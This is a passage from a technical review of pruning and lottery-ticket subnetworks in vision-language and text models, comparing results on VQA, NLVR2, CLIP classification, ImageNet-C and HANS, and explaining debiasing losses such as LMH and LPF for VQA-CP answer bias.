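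Starting from BERT's weights does surprisingly little harm on some tasks. BERT was pre-trained only on text, yet with the ticket's mask and retraining it reaches 67.98 on VQA. UNITER's own pre-training started from BERT's weights, so a mask made for UNITER may fit structure that was already present in BERT. The VQA result therefore doesn't establish that the mask matters more than the weights. On NLVR2, where the model has to compare two photographs with a sentence, BERT's weights give only 54.15, so the weights from image-text pre-training seem indispensable for that task.

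For the last control, Gan and colleagues shuffled UNITER's weights within each layer, which kept each layer's values but changed their positions. The VCR score fell to 6.25, exactly the chance level for picking one of four answers and one of four reasons. Image retrieval fell from 70.15 to 38.94. Keeping the distribution of weight sizes therefore does not make up for losing the arrangement learned in pre-training. The control is somewhat harsh, though, because magnitude pruning favours large weights, and after shuffling the surviving positions hold a random sample of large and small ones.

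As with BERT, rewinding made no notable difference on VQA, apart from a minor gain at 90% sparsity.

### One mask for several tasks

Gan and colleagues also looked for a single mask that would serve every task, by pruning UNITER on its pre-training tasks, such as predicting hidden words and judging whether an image and a caption belong together. They then retrained the resulting subnetwork on each of the seven tasks. The losses below are percentages of the dense score. The last two rows follow from the individual scores:

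| Sparsity | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss over eight scores | 1.00% | 1.88% | 3.90% | 6.80% |
| Average loss without VCR | 0.52% | 1.10% | 2.66% | 4.78% |
| Loss on VCR | 4.3% | 7.4% | 12.6% | 20.9% |
| Scores at or above 99% of dense | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Gan and colleagues call these subnetworks universally transferable and report that they reach, on average, 98% of the full model's accuracy at 60% sparsity and 96% at 70%. The loss varies widely across tasks. At 60%, VCR accounts for about half of the total loss, while VQA loses only 0.3%. At 70%, no score meets the relaxed standard, although GQA misses it by only 0.02 points. The BERT study used "universal" more strictly, requiring a subnetwork to match the full model on every task.

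Masks from individual tasks also transferred better in UNITER than in BERT. Chen and colleagues found that most single-task masks in BERT did not carry over to other tasks. In UNITER, every task's mask worked reasonably well on every other task, though the pre-training mask generally transferred best. At 70% sparsity on VCR, the pre-training mask beat the masks from other tasks by 0.71% to 2.69%. On GQA, the mask from VQA did better than GQA's own. Both tasks consist of questions about images, and VQA has more training data, so its mask may be a less noisy estimate of the same subnetwork. Part of the contrast with BERT again comes from the standard used, since a mask can transfer well without matching the full model.

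Masks found on different tasks differ in which weights they keep. Gan and colleagues measured the overlap between two masks as the number of weights both keep divided by the number at least one keeps. The pre-training mask overlaps most with the masks from VQA, NLVR2 and SNLI-VE, and least with those from GQA, RefCOCO+ and retrieval. Yet at 70% sparsity, the pre-training mask loses only 1.0% on GQA, less than on VQA. Different sets of weights can therefore serve a task almost equally well, so a ticket is better understood as one of many adequate subnetworks than as the part of the model that does the task.

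Image classifiers show similar transfer. *The Lottery Tickets Hypothesis for Supervised and Self-supervised Pre-training in Computer Vision* (2020) reports that masks from three kinds of image pre-training all transferred to several classification datasets. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2024), in *Finding Lottery Tickets in Vision Models via Data-driven Spectral Foresight Pruning*, avoided the repeated training. They scored each weight by its estimated influence on how the network would train, and removed the low-scoring ones before fine-tuning. On pre-trained vision models, the remaining subnetworks performed comparably to the dense models on several tasks.

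### LXMERT, ViLT and the untouched object detector

Gan and colleagues then repeated the search on two other models:

| | Sparsity | VQA: dense | VQA: ticket | VQA: random mask | NLVR2: dense | NLVR2: ticket | NLVR2: random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 70% | 69.95 | 69.29 | 65.22 | 74.90 | 74.03 | 51.38 |
| ViLT | 30% | 70.88 | 70.51 | 65.16 | 75.82 | 75.22 | 56.14 |

LXMERT behaves much like UNITER, which suggests that using one stream or two makes little difference here. (Its NLVR2 ticket averages slightly less than the required 74.15.) ViLT tolerates far less pruning. Removing 30% of its weights at random lowers its VQA score by 5.7 points, a larger drop than LXMERT shows when 70% of its weights are removed at random.

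The obvious difference is that UNITER and LXMERT use an unpruned object detector. ViLT has no detector, so its transformer has to do the visual recognition itself.

UNITER and LXMERT look easier to prune than they are because their detector is left intact. First, the reported sparsity doesn't count the detector's weights. If a detector had as many weights as the transformer, removing 70% of the transformer would remove only 35% of the whole system, which is close to ViLT's figure. Second, the detector still describes the image at full quality, so the pruned transformer only has to combine those descriptions with the text. A fair comparison would prune the detector too, which Gan and colleagues left for future work.

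Results on newer models suggest that the detector is only part of the explanation. Farina, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *MULTIFLOW*, pruned two models that process image squares directly, BLIP and XVLM, and included the image encoders in the pruning. They wanted one mask for all tasks and used no task data to find it. Their score multiplies a weight's magnitude by the average strength of the signals leaving its input neuron and of those arriving at its output neuron. To prevent the method from wiping out whole layers, they let plain magnitudes decide how many weights each layer keeps, with separate rankings for the image, text and fusion parts. Then they fine-tuned the subnetwork on each task:

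| | Dense | 63% sparsity | 75% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, VQA | 76.31 | 73.74 | 70.09 |
| XVLM, VQA | 76.92 | 76.02 | 74.81 |
| BLIP, finding the caption | 80.72 | 76.31 | 65.73 |
| XVLM, finding the caption | 78.18 | 77.35 | 73.87 |

At 63% sparsity, XVLM keeps 98.8% of its VQA score and 98.9% of its caption-retrieval score. Both fall just short of the relaxed standard, but XVLM reaches them at about twice ViLT's sparsity and without a protected detector. BLIP does noticeably worse with the same method. Farina and colleagues suspect that the weights that combine images and text are critical, and that XVLM is less fragile because it cleanly separates its image, text and fusion layers. ViLT, which uses one transformer for all three jobs, would fit that explanation, but these models also differ in size and pre-training.

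The gap between tasks widens at extreme sparsity. At 90%, XVLM loses about 12% of its VQA score but about 40% of its caption-retrieval score, and pruned BLIP hardly works. A model's "maximum sparsity" therefore depends heavily on the task used to measure it.

### Adversarial training and ordinary accuracy

One of Gan and colleagues' experiments sounds as if it concerns robustness. In adversarial training, an inner search looks for a small change δ to the input that makes the model's error as large as possible:

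max L(f(x + δ; m ⊙ θ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the right answer and ε limits the size of the change. The model then trains on both the clean and altered inputs, with an added penalty if its outputs on the two differ. The changes apply to the vectors for words and image regions, so they don't correspond to an edited photograph or a reworded question.

Retraining the pre-training mask in this way improved all six scores that Gan and colleagues report. At 60% sparsity, the VQA score rose from 70.41 to 70.80 and the NLVR2 score from 75.52 to 76.70. When they used adversarial training in the search itself, tickets at 80% sparsity did about as well as ordinary tickets at 70%.

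But these scores are from the usual, unaltered test sets, so the experiment did not test whether the tickets withstand altered inputs or any other distribution shift. Adversarial training acts here as a regulariser, reducing overfitting. Earlier work had already found that it helps dense models of this kind, so some of the gain probably has nothing to do with sparsity.

### Tickets in CLIP

Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Instant Soup*, searched for tickets in CLIP. They fine-tuned it as an image classifier on six standard datasets and used the text encoder only to supply a fixed final layer. The table gives one sparsity for each dataset:

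| | Sparsity | Dense | Random | One-shot | Iterative | Instant Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 80% | 99.61 | 97.42 | 98.87 | 99.38 | 99.61 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 70% | about 97.4 | 89.85 | 95.02 | 96.69 | 96.93 |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 60% | 99.08 | 93.65 | 97.84 | 98.35 | 99.01 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 60% | 97.60 | 74.51 | 95.31 | 96.42 | 96.82 |
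| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 60% | 89.35 | 45.20 | 80.39 | 84.25 | 85.11 |
| Cars (models of car) | 30% | 76.43 | 9.11 | 71.95 | 73.97 | 75.13 |

By Gan and colleagues' 99% standard, iterative pruning finds relaxed tickets for digits, house numbers and road signs at 60% to 80% sparsity. It narrowly misses that standard on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the pruned model scores five points below the dense model at 60% sparsity, and on Cars, pruning fails the standard even at 30%. CIFAR-100 and Cars have the most classes, which suggests that fine distinctions need more of the network, though six datasets are limited evidence.

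Instant Soup finds and fine-tunes a subnetwork with about as much computation as fine-tuning the full model once. Before each pruning step, it trains several copies of the network for only 10 to 100 steps each, using different settings and samples of data, and prunes each copy to get a rough mask. It merges these masks to average out their errors and then trims the result to the right sparsity. Its advantage over iterative pruning grows with sparsity. On CIFAR-100 at 80% sparsity, Instant Soup scores 71.09 and iterative pruning 65.38, but both are far below the dense model. Instant Soup continues from the current weights instead of resetting them, so its subnetworks aren't winning tickets in the original sense.

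Jaiswal and colleagues argue that a compute-intensive search is unnecessary at low sparsity because one-shot and iterative pruning find nearly the same mask. On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between the two masks was 96%, 99% and 94% at 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since two unrelated masks that each keep 90% of the weights would have a similarity of about 90%. But at 30% sparsity, chance would give only about 70%, so the evidence supports the argument reasonably well there.

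All six test sets resemble the data used for fine-tuning. CLIP is valued mainly for its accuracy on unfamiliar images, but these experiments did not measure how much of that accuracy the tickets keep.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Regularized Mask Tuning*, used masks to adapt CLIP. They froze the weights of its image encoder and learned which ones to remove, using up to 16 labelled images per class. Removing an average of 2.56% of the parameters improved accuracy over unadapted CLIP by 18.73% across 11 datasets. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, removing 0.16% improved accuracy by 44.40%.

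Zheng and colleagues argue that the pre-trained weights already contain the knowledge a task needs and that other weights obscure it. The results show that deletion alone can adapt a model. But the comparison model was not trained on any labelled images from the task, and deleting even 0.16% of an encoder with tens of millions of weights means choosing many thousands of them, so mask training could have learned something new from the labels. A network that keeps 97% of its weights is also weak evidence of how small a sufficient subnetwork can be.

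### How much of a ticket's accuracy comes from retraining?

More recent work on large models has mostly replaced iterative searches with pruning once. *Prune Once* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested PORTA, a method that involves no retraining. PORTA resembles Wanda, but multiplies a weight's magnitude by the variance of its input instead of the input's overall size. It also removes fewer weights from layers whose outputs vary more.

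A large CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.45% to 70.29% at 55% sparsity, 59.66% at 60% and 31.38% at 65%. At these sparsities, UNITER's retrained tickets still reach about 99% of the dense score. The models and tasks differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of retraining.

A direct comparison appears in the same paper. Kang and colleagues pruned CLIP to 60% sparsity with both PORTA and Farina and colleagues' method, then measured how often the model ranked a correct caption first, before and after fine-tuning:

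| | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 68.56 | not reported |
| MULTIFLOW, 60% sparsity | 0.04 | 57.74 |
| PORTA, 60% sparsity | 60.14 | 74.40 |

The MULTIFLOW subnetwork was useless before fine-tuning and scored 57.74 after it. A subnetwork can therefore score well after retraining even if its mask destroyed nearly everything the model could do. PORTA's 74.40 is higher than the dense model's 68.56, but the dense model was not fine-tuned in this comparison, so the result doesn't show that the subnetwork is a winning ticket.

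Studies of models built on large language models also rely on some retraining after pruning. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that pruning damages both language ability and the alignment between images and text. Its repair methods include fine-tuning only the projector that links the image encoder to the language model, or fine-tuning the projector and language model together, with the image encoder fixed. *Compressing LLMs with MoP* (2026) describes pruning LLaVA-1.5 7B and then fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a text-only instruction dataset. On two sets of questions about images, the fine-tuned models scored up to 23.71 points higher than the pruned models without fine-tuning. Much of the damage that this fine-tuning repaired may therefore have been to the model's handling of language.

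## Does pruning harm robustness in image-only and text-only models?

Researchers tested pruned image classifiers and text models under distribution shift before testing pruned multimodal models. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2022, and its conclusions conflict. Pruning made networks noticeably worse on noisy photographs in some experiments, but in others the pruned network matched or outperformed the dense one. The networks are small by today's standards, but the disagreement is still useful because much of it stems from differences in how each team pruned and what it measured.

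### Gradual pruning and corrupted photographs

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and removed its smallest weights gradually during training. They then tested it, with no further training, on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to the ImageNet test photographs at five strengths. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

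| | Dense | 70% sparsity | 90% sparsity | Points lost at 90% | Relative loss at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.68 | 75.02 | 72.60 | 4.08 | 5.3% |
| Brightness | 69.49 | 67.50 | 64.12 | 5.37 | 7.7% |
| Fog | 56.21 | 54.46 | 50.36 | 5.85 | 10.4% |
| Zoom blur | 37.16 | 34.60 | 31.78 | 5.38 | 14.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.43 | 42.01 | 32.88 | 12.55 | 27.6% |
| Shot noise | 43.82 | 39.88 | 30.80 | 13.02 | 29.7% |
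| Impulse noise | 42.23 | 37.91 | 25.29 | 16.94 | 40.1% |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning makes models much more sensitive to corruption, and report losses of up to 40%. That figure is relative to the dense model's accuracy on the same corruption, which makes any loss look larger where the dense model was already weak. In percentage points, the 90% sparse network lost between 4 and 6 points on nine of the twelve corruptions in their full results, not much more than the 4 points it lost on ordinary photographs. It lost 12 to 17 points on the other three, which are all kinds of noise. The experiment is therefore good evidence that heavy gradual pruning makes a network sensitive to noise, but much weaker evidence that it makes a network fragile in general.

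They also used ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers tend to get them wrong. The dense model's accuracy was 0.89%, and it fell to 0.36% at 90% sparsity. This is a relative loss of 60%, but the dense model classified only about 67 images correctly, compared with about 27 for the pruned model.

Even on ordinary photographs, pruning affected some classes more than others. At 70% sparsity, 372 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes changed in accuracy by significantly more or less than the network as a whole. At 30% sparsity there were 68 such classes, not far above the 50 or so that chance alone would produce at the 5% significance threshold Hooker and colleagues used. Volunteers judged that 44% of the images on which pruned and dense networks typically disagreed required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 9% of other images. This fits the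 results from CLIP, where pruning did the most harm on datasets with many similar classes.

### Prune potential

In 2021, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, in *Lost in Pruning*, turned the question around. Instead of choosing a sparsity and measuring the loss, they chose an acceptable loss and measured how much they could prune. They call the answer the prune potential of a network with weights θ on data from a distribution D:

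P(θ, D) = max 1 − ‖m‖₀/|θ|, over masks m for which E(m ⊙ θ̂, D) − E(θ, D) ≤ δ

Here E is the error rate, θ̂ holds the weights after pruning and retraining, and δ is half a percentage point. In practice, nobody can search every mask, so the prune potential is the highest sparsity at which a particular pruning procedure stays within the margin. Liebenwein and colleagues pruned a trained network in rounds and retrained it on ordinary images after each round. They then measured prune potential on ordinary test images and on corrupted ones:

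| | Single weights: ordinary | Single weights: corrupted | Whole filters: ordinary | Whole filters: corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| WRN16-8 (a wide ResNet), CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% | 13.7% | 13.5% |

The figures for corrupted images are averages over many corruptions, and results for some corruptions were much worse than the average. With Gaussian, impulse or shot noise, ResNet20's prune potential fell almost to zero.

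Prune potential can make a small difference look like a large one. Suppose a dense network scores 70.0% on noisy photographs and every pruned version scores 69.4%. The network's prune potential is zero because even the lightest pruning lowers accuracy by more than half a point, yet the loss at any sparsity is only 0.6 points.

A second measure in the same paper gives a better idea of size. The excess error of a network is its error on shifted data minus its error on ordinary data:

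e(θ, D′) = E(θ, D′) − E(θ, D)

If pruning reduced accuracy equally on every test distribution, the pruned and dense networks would have the same excess error. Liebenwein and colleagues found that a pruned ResNet20's excess error was higher than the dense network's by up to about 2 points when they removed single weights, and by up to about 3 points when they removed whole filters. Pruning therefore did extra harm under distribution shift, but the harm was modest on average.

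They could undo much of it by adding nine of the corruptions to the training images. Prune potential then held up better on the corruptions they had left out, although it remained low or erratic for some of them. This was a fairly easy test, because the left-out corruptions came from the same four families as the training ones (noise, blur, weather and digital effects). They advise practitioners not to prune at all if unexpected shifts may occur.

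### Was the pruning method to blame?

In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) argued that these losses were avoidable. They suggested that earlier researchers had used unsuitable pruning methods or had started from networks with too few weights to spare. To test this, they pruned five architectures to 50%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 95% sparsity with six methods, and repeated every combination five times, for a total of 750 pruned networks. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its ordinary test images and on CIFAR-10-C, a version with 15 types of corruption.

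| Method | Procedure | Accuracy on corrupted images, compared with dense |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train, prune once, train briefly | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | Prune throughout training | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Weight rewinding | Prune in rounds, each time resetting weights to early values | Moderately higher |
| Learning-rate rewinding | Prune in rounds, each time repeating the full training schedule from the current weights | Moderately higher |
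| Edgepopup | Learn a mask over random weights and never train the weights | Higher in most cases |
| Biprop | Learn a mask over random weights and reduce each weight to one of two values | Higher in most cases |

The rewinding methods also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary images. The last two methods, which prune at initialisation, sometimes lost a little accuracy on ordinary images but still gained on corrupted ones. These gains count as effective robustness because they can't come from a generally better classifier.

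Diffenderfer and colleagues got similar results in a second test. They added wave patterns of a single frequency to the images, which covered a wider range of disturbances than the 15 corruptions. In an eight-layer network at 80% sparsity, pruning at initialisation reduced the error on some patterns by up to 50 percentage points, while fine-tuning and gradual pruning increased it by up to 10 points in some cases.

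This is strong evidence that the choice of method matters. That choice explains the results of Hooker and colleagues well, since they pruned gradually, but it doesn't explain those of Liebenwein and colleagues. They used learning-rate rewinding (retraining on the full schedule after every round without resetting the weights), which was one of the methods that helped in Diffenderfer and colleagues' experiments.

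Diffenderfer and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and rely instead on the other half of their explanation, the size of the starting network. The wide ResNet supports that explanation, since its prune potential fell by only 2.3 points under corruption. But VGG16's fell by 17.1 points, almost as much as ResNet20's 18.2, even though VGG16 is far larger. Size alone doesn't predict how much prune potential a network will lose, and "sufficiently overparameterised" is hard to test without a way to say in advance which networks qualify.

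The comparison between methods is also not fully controlled. If each round of rewinding removes 20% of the remaining weights, reaching 95% sparsity takes 14 rounds, so the larger networks trained for roughly 14 times as many steps as their dense baselines. With learning-rate rewinding, the surviving weights benefit from all of that training, and a dense network trained for equally long might have become more robust too. This matters less for weight rewinding, which discards most of the progress at each reset. The dense versions of the plain convolutional networks also used a different optimiser from the pruned ones. For ResNet-18, the dense baseline had a slightly different and better-performing design than the rewound networks, which if anything put rewinding at a disadvantage.

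The most impressive single result has a similar problem. A wide ResNet at 96% sparsity, trained with a strong data-augmentation method, reached 91.24% on CIFAR-10-C, more than two points above ResNeXt-29, a dense network that held the record among methods trained only on CIFAR-10 images. But the pruned network started as a different, larger architecture. The result is a good reason to prune a large network instead of training a small one, but it doesn't show that the large network benefited from pruning.

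### Later tests on images

More recent experiments add qualified support for the view that sparsity need not harm robustness. *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (Wu, Xiao et al., 2024) studied networks that are sparse from the start of training. The method repeatedly removes the smallest weights and adds new connections elsewhere, either at random or where the gradient is largest. On CIFAR-100-C, a ResNet34 trained this way at 50% sparsity beat its dense counterpart on 18 of 19 corruptions.

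On ImageNet-C, Wu and colleagues saw the clearest gains on noise, which had done the most damage in Hooker and colleagues' tests. At the highest strength, one variant improved accuracy on Gaussian and impulse noise by nearly 25% relative to the dense network. But that variant was only 10% sparse, while the worst of the earlier results came at 90% sparsity. The two findings are compatible if removing a few weights during training helps against noise but removing most of them hurts.

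In *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet, so their work is closer to the pruning of large pre-trained models. They adapted three such networks to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and compressed each in 15 ways, eight of which involved pruning to 50% sparsity. On both datasets, 69% of the compressed networks made no more errors on corrupted images than the original.

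Part of this improvement probably comes from extra training. The best result on CIFAR-10 came from a ResNet-50 that combined pruning with shared weights and 8-bit storage. It made 23% fewer errors than the original on corrupted images, but it had also become a better classifier overall. Its accuracy on clean images rose from 88% to 92.67%, which is a larger reduction in errors (39%).

Pruning alone had little effect on the robustness of MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. At 50% sparsity, its errors on corrupted images rose by 5% on CIFAR-10 and stayed level on CIFAR-100. This is roughly consistent with Hooker and colleagues' results at moderate sparsity.

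### Moving a ticket between kinds of review

An early study of text addresses a similar but different question. In *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts*, Desai, Zhan and Aly (2019) trained a small convolutional network to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative in five categories: books, electronics, films, CDs and home goods. They removed 35% of the remaining weights in each of 20 rounds, reaching 99.98% sparsity. Then they applied the pruning mask from one category to a network for another.

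Up to 90% sparsity, masks from books and electronics performed about 3% to 5% worse than tickets found in the new category itself. Masks from CDs did better than the new category's own tickets, even above 99% sparsity, and Desai and colleagues could not explain why. Resetting the surviving weights to their original values instead of new random ones made little difference until about 96% sparsity. Beyond that point, the networks with random values became unstable.

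However, Desai and colleagues retrained every network on reviews from the new category before testing it, so the experiment measures how well the pruning mask transfers, not accuracy under distribution shift.

### BERT and misleading cues

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, ran the test that Desai and colleagues did not. In most of their experiments, they trained and pruned BERT on familiar data, chose the best version using familiar data only, and then tested it on shifted data. Instead of adding noise or blur, each shifted test set makes a spurious cue from the training data unreliable:

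| Task | Familiar data | Misleading cue | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | MNLI | If the sentences share many words, the answer is usually yes | HANS |
| Do two questions ask the same thing? | QQP | If the questions share many words, the answer is usually yes | PAWS |
| Does the evidence support a claim? | FEVER | The wording of the claim alone often reveals the answer | FEVER-Symmetric |

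For instance, "the lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't follow from "the judge thanked the lawyer", although both sentences use the same words. A model that relies on shared words will get this wrong.

Liu and colleagues looked for subnetworks in three settings, using iterative magnitude pruning and mask training in the first two and only mask training in the third. They also compared ordinary training with a debiasing loss, which gives less weight to examples that a model could get right from the cue alone.

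In the first setting, BERT was fine-tuned and then pruned. With an ordinary loss, subnetworks kept at least 95% of the dense model's score on familiar data at up to 70% sparsity, and did slightly better than the dense model on the shifted datasets HANS and PAWS. Using the debiasing loss during pruning raised scores on shifted data further but slightly lowered them on familiar data. With mask training, the improvement came entirely from deleting weights, so a BERT model that relied on misleading cues already contained a subnetwork that relied on them less.

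When Liu and colleagues started from a BERT model they had fine-tuned with the debiasing loss, pruning no longer improved performance. The subnetworks roughly matched the dense model on both kinds of data at up to 70% sparsity.

The second setting follows the lottery ticket procedure. Liu and colleagues used mask training with the debiasing loss to find subnetworks, reset their weights to the pre-trained values and fine-tuned them. Even with ordinary fine-tuning, these subnetworks did better on shifted data than a dense BERT fine-tuned in the same way. In most cases, fine-tuning them with the debiasing loss gave clearly better results still. A good mask therefore offers some protection against learning the cue, but the training that follows also matters.

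In the third setting, BERT's pre-trained weights stayed fixed and only a mask over them was learned. Below 50% sparsity, these subnetworks were about as good as a fully fine-tuned dense model on both kinds of data, provided the subnetworks and the dense model used the same loss.

Most of the results for the standard BERT model are in graphs, but Liu and colleagues give numbers for two related models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base. They fine-tuned each in the ordinary way and then learned a mask with the debiasing loss:

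| | BERT-large, MNLI | BERT-large, HANS | RoBERTa-base, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ordinary loss | 86.84 | 69.44 | 68.33 |
| Dense, debiasing loss | 86.25 | 76.27 | 76.15 |
| 50% sparsity | 85.47 | 75.40 | 75.17 |
| 70% sparsity | 77.54 | 60.19 | 68.63 |
| 70% sparsity, reached gradually | 84.83 | 70.18 | 71.95 |

Compared with the first row, the BERT-large subnetwork at 50% sparsity gains 6 points on HANS and loses 1.4 on MNLI. The second row is a fairer comparison because its dense models were also trained with the debiasing loss, and the subnetwork scores slightly below the dense BERT-large there on both tests. The gain in robustness therefore comes from debiasing, and pruning half the weights preserves nearly all of it.

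Robustness is much harder to preserve at high sparsity. Some BERT-large runs failed altogether when the mask was trained at a fixed 70% sparsity, which is why the average is so low. Raising sparsity gradually from 50% to 70% mostly solved this. For the standard BERT model at 90% sparsity, one such experiment gave 52.56 on HANS, where guessing gives 50.

PAWS scores can also be misleading at high sparsity. They sometimes rose just as the score on familiar data collapsed. A biased model calls most PAWS pairs duplicates when most are not, so it does worse than random guessing. A badly damaged network can therefore look more robust than a working one.

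To see how good a subnetwork could be, Liu and colleagues also added training examples from the shifted datasets to the mask search. Subnetworks of fine-tuned BERT at 20% to 70% sparsity then reached nearly 100% on HANS, while staying close to the dense model on MNLI. A subnetwork at 50% sparsity still scored nearly 90% on HANS after its weights were reset and fine-tuned on MNLI in the ordinary way. Because the mask search used 30,000 examples of the same kind as those in the test, these scores don't measure robustness to an unfamiliar shift. But they show that BERT contains the weights needed for an almost unbiased answer, even if training on familiar data doesn't isolate them.

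Liu and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Du and colleagues (2021), who found that pruning generally made BERT less robust to misleading cues. Du and colleagues pruned only models fine-tuned in the ordinary way, without debiasing. That explains only part of the difference, because Liu and colleagues saw small gains on two tasks even with ordinary pruning.

### Why the results disagree

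The effects of the pruning method and the amount of retraining are hard to separate. Methods that prune once and retrain briefly did worst, but those that did better usually also involved more training. A dense baseline with the same training budget would help distinguish the two effects.

The kind of shift matters at least as much. Noise makes the useful information in an image harder to extract, and heavily pruned networks often have trouble with it. HANS keeps the sentences readable and only removes the benefit of a shortcut. Pruning could easily make a network worse at handling noise but better at doing without a shortcut, and researchers still dispute why it would have either effect.

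The size of the task may also explain some of the optimistic results. Hooker and colleagues' network for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, lost 0.4 points of ordinary accuracy at 90% sparsity, compared with 4.1 points for their ImageNet network. Diffenderfer and colleagues' gains are all on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Wu and colleagues' gain on ImageNet-C is at 10% sparsity. None of these experiments shows a heavily pruned network becoming more robust on a task as large as ImageNet.

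Most of the image networks also started from random weights, so their results may not apply to large pre-trained models. The BERT experiments are closer because BERT is pre-trained, and the misleading cues they test closely resemble answer bias in visual question answering.

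## Can a vision-language model be pruned and made robust to answer bias together?

A vision-language model can be pruned and made robust to answer bias together on the standard benchmark for that bias. Si and colleagues removed half of LXMERT's weights and raised its accuracy on shifted questions from 48% to 66%. Most of the improvement came from a debiasing loss, which helps the dense model almost as much. The benchmark is also unusually easy to exploit. On a stricter benchmark, the same approach gained less than half a point, although pruning did almost no harm there either.

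### How VQA-CP v2 changes the answers

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built VQA-CP v2 (CP for "changing priors") by redistributing the questions of VQA v2, the usual set of questions about photographs. They pooled the training and validation questions and grouped them by answer and by question type, using 65 types defined by a question's first few words. For example, "what color is the" questions with the answer "white" form one group, and those with the answer "black" form another. They then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set.

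They chose the groups so that the test set would use familiar vocabulary. About 99% of the distinct content words in the test questions also occur in the training questions. The training and test photographs come from the same collection, so the main difference is which answers go with which wording. In an earlier version of the dataset, for example, the most common answer to "what sport" questions was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in testing.

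The effect on accuracy is large:

| | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the type's most common training answer | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| A model that reads only the question | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| MCB, winner of the 2016 VQA challenge | 59.71 | 36.33 |
| LXMERT | 71.01 | 47.19 |

The first three rows are from Agrawal and colleagues. The LXMERT row is from *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022), which has the same lead author as the pruning study. The first method would score zero on VQA-CP v2 if the people who wrote the answers always agreed.

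### Training against answer bias

All three debiasing losses in the pruning study use a second, deliberately biased model that predicts the answer without seeing the image. Training examples that this model can guess correctly then count for less in training the main model. At test time, only the main model answers. Si and colleagues use a very simple biased model that outputs each answer's frequency in the training data for that question type.

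They rely mostly on LMH, short for "Learned-Mixin +H", from Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. During training, LMH combines the main model's probabilities p_m with the biased model's probabilities p_b:

p̂ = softmax(log p_m + g · log p_b)

The loss is then computed from p̂ instead of p_m. The number g sets how much the biased model counts.

Suppose 80% of the training questions of some type have the answer "yes", so p_b is (0.8, 0.2), and the main model predicts (0.6, 0.4) for one of them. With g = 1, the formula multiplies the two predictions to get 0.48 and 0.08, then rescales them to (0.857, 0.143). The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability. If the right answer is "yes", combining the predictions lowers the loss from 0.51 to 0.15, and the model learns little from the example. If it is "no", the loss rises from 0.92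 to 1.95, and the model learns more.

This also changes the main model's best prediction when the image doesn't help. The combined prediction fits the training data best at (0.8, 0.2), and the biased model already supplies that. The main model therefore does best by predicting (0.5, 0.5), which doesn't favor "yes".

In practice, g can't stay at 1. Clark and colleagues tested the version with g fixed at 1 on UpDn, a smaller model without image-text pre-training, and accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose only from 39.18 to 39.93. One reason is that the main model may learn to predict when the biased model will be wrong and cancel out its output. In an experiment where an artificial cue suggested one of three labels, the fixed version gave the suggested label a probability of only 22.5% when the cue was unreliable, whereas an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

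LMH therefore learns g for each example, as g = log(1 + exp(w · h)), where h is the main model's last internal vector and w is a list of learned weights. This raised UpDn's accuracy to 48.69. But the model can still absorb the bias into p_m and set g to zero. To discourage this, LMH adds a penalty proportional to the entropy of softmax(g · log p_b), which is highest when the biased model has no influence. With the penalty, accuracy reached 52.05. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the test set, which they acknowledge is an important caveat.

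(The example above is simplified. These models treat every possible answer as a separate decision about whether it is right, so the real calculation runs over thousands of two-way choices.)

LPF, from Liang, Hu and Zhu (2021), in *LPF*, leaves the prediction alone and changes the weight of each example:

loss = −(1 − α)^γ · log p_m(right answer)

Here α is the probability that the biased model gives to the right answer, and γ sets the strength of the correction. These are the losses for the same two cases:

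| Right answer | Ordinary loss | LMH, g = 1 | LPF, γ = 1 | LPF, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |
| "no" | 0.92 | 1.95 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

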